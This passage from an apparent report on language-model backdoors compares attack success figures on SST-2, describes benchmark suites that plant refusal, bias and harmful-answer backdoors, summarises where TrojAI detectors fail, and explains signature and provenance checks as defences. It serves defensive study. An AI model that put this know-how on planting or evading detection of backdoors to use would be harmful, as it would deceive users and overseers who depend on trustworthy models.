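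Ren and colleagues measured 93.3% for ICLAttack on SST-2 with Llama 2 7B, so two careful comparisons disagree about whether the attack works at all. The chat version of the model or a different choice of demonstrations could explain the disagreement. Users cannot treat either figure as the risk to their own classifier.

Liu and colleagues report that an attack that hides the backdoor in the instructions succeeded on 100% of SST-2 inputs with Llama 2 7B Chat, while five of the seven attacks that train weights succeeded on 51.5% to 81.5%. This is an exception to their conclusion that attacks that train weights consistently beat attacks through the prompt in classification. However, the classifier got only 83.5% of clean reviews right under the instruction attack, compared with at least 92.3% under the attacks that train weights. For few-shot users, the instruction attack matters more than the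 average of each group because it works this well without any training.

More recent suites use newer models and a wider range of behaviours. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) plants six kinds of backdoor in Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Only one makes the model misclassify sentiment. Others make it refuse requests, give biased answers or give harmful answers it would otherwise withhold. No two behaviours share both a trigger and a method of attack, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising one trigger or training procedure.

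TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, tested detectors on models that the competing teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on backdoors weaker than the ones the detectors were built for. In a round with large language models, the four best detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly when each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, most detectors did only slightly worse on weaker backdoors. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result shows that a perfect benchmark score can depend on the strength of the backdoors in the benchmark.

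The testers in these benchmarks know which models contain backdoors and what the triggers are. In one TrojAI experiment, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal vectors were very good at detecting when a backdoor was active, but they had to be trained on texts containing the real trigger. A user who downloads a model has no such texts and can only use a detector that someone else has tested on other models.

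### Evidence about where the parts came from

Verifying a model file's origin can provide evidence that tests on clean text cannot. Changing a single weight changes the file's checksum, even if the change has no effect until a trigger appears. Comparing checksums can therefore detect changes anywhere in the file, including those that affect behaviour the user would never think to test. Reese and colleagues recommend combining origin checks with run-time filtering and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough.

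A checksum is only as trustworthy as the place it comes from. Someone who uploads a tampered model can publish a matching checksum next to it. A digital signature deals with this by tying the checksum to a key that only the developer should hold:

1. The developer calculates the checksum of the released files and signs it with a private key.
2. The user obtains the matching public key from somewhere other than the download page.
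3. The user recalculates the checksum and uses the public key to confirm that the developer signed that value.

The check should cover the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights, since a change to any of them can alter the classifier's answers. It doesn't work on a converted model, because pruning the weights or storing them at lower precision changes the file and therefore its checksum. The user then has to trust whoever converted the model, or download the original and convert it themselves.

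Soft prompts are harder to verify because there is usually no official version to compare them with. A signature shows who published a prompt but not how they trained it. A useful record would name the exact base model, training data, code and settings, so that someone else could repeat the training. The new vectors would probably differ from the published ones because training involves randomness, and even if both prompts gave the same outputs on clean inputs, the published one could still contain a backdoor. A user who can repeat the training would do better to use their own retrained prompt.

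A record of who wrote each text prompt and demonstration, and when it last changed, is more useful than a signature on the whole file. If software selects demonstrations from a pool, the application can also log which ones it used for each answer. After a suspicious result, the user can see whether the same few items keep appearing and who added them.

A valid signature cannot rule out poisoned pre-training text, because a developer unaware of the poisoning would still sign the model. Reese and colleagues also point out that insiders with legitimate access can insert triggers or poison data more easily than outsiders, and a model that an insider altered before release will pass every check of its origin.
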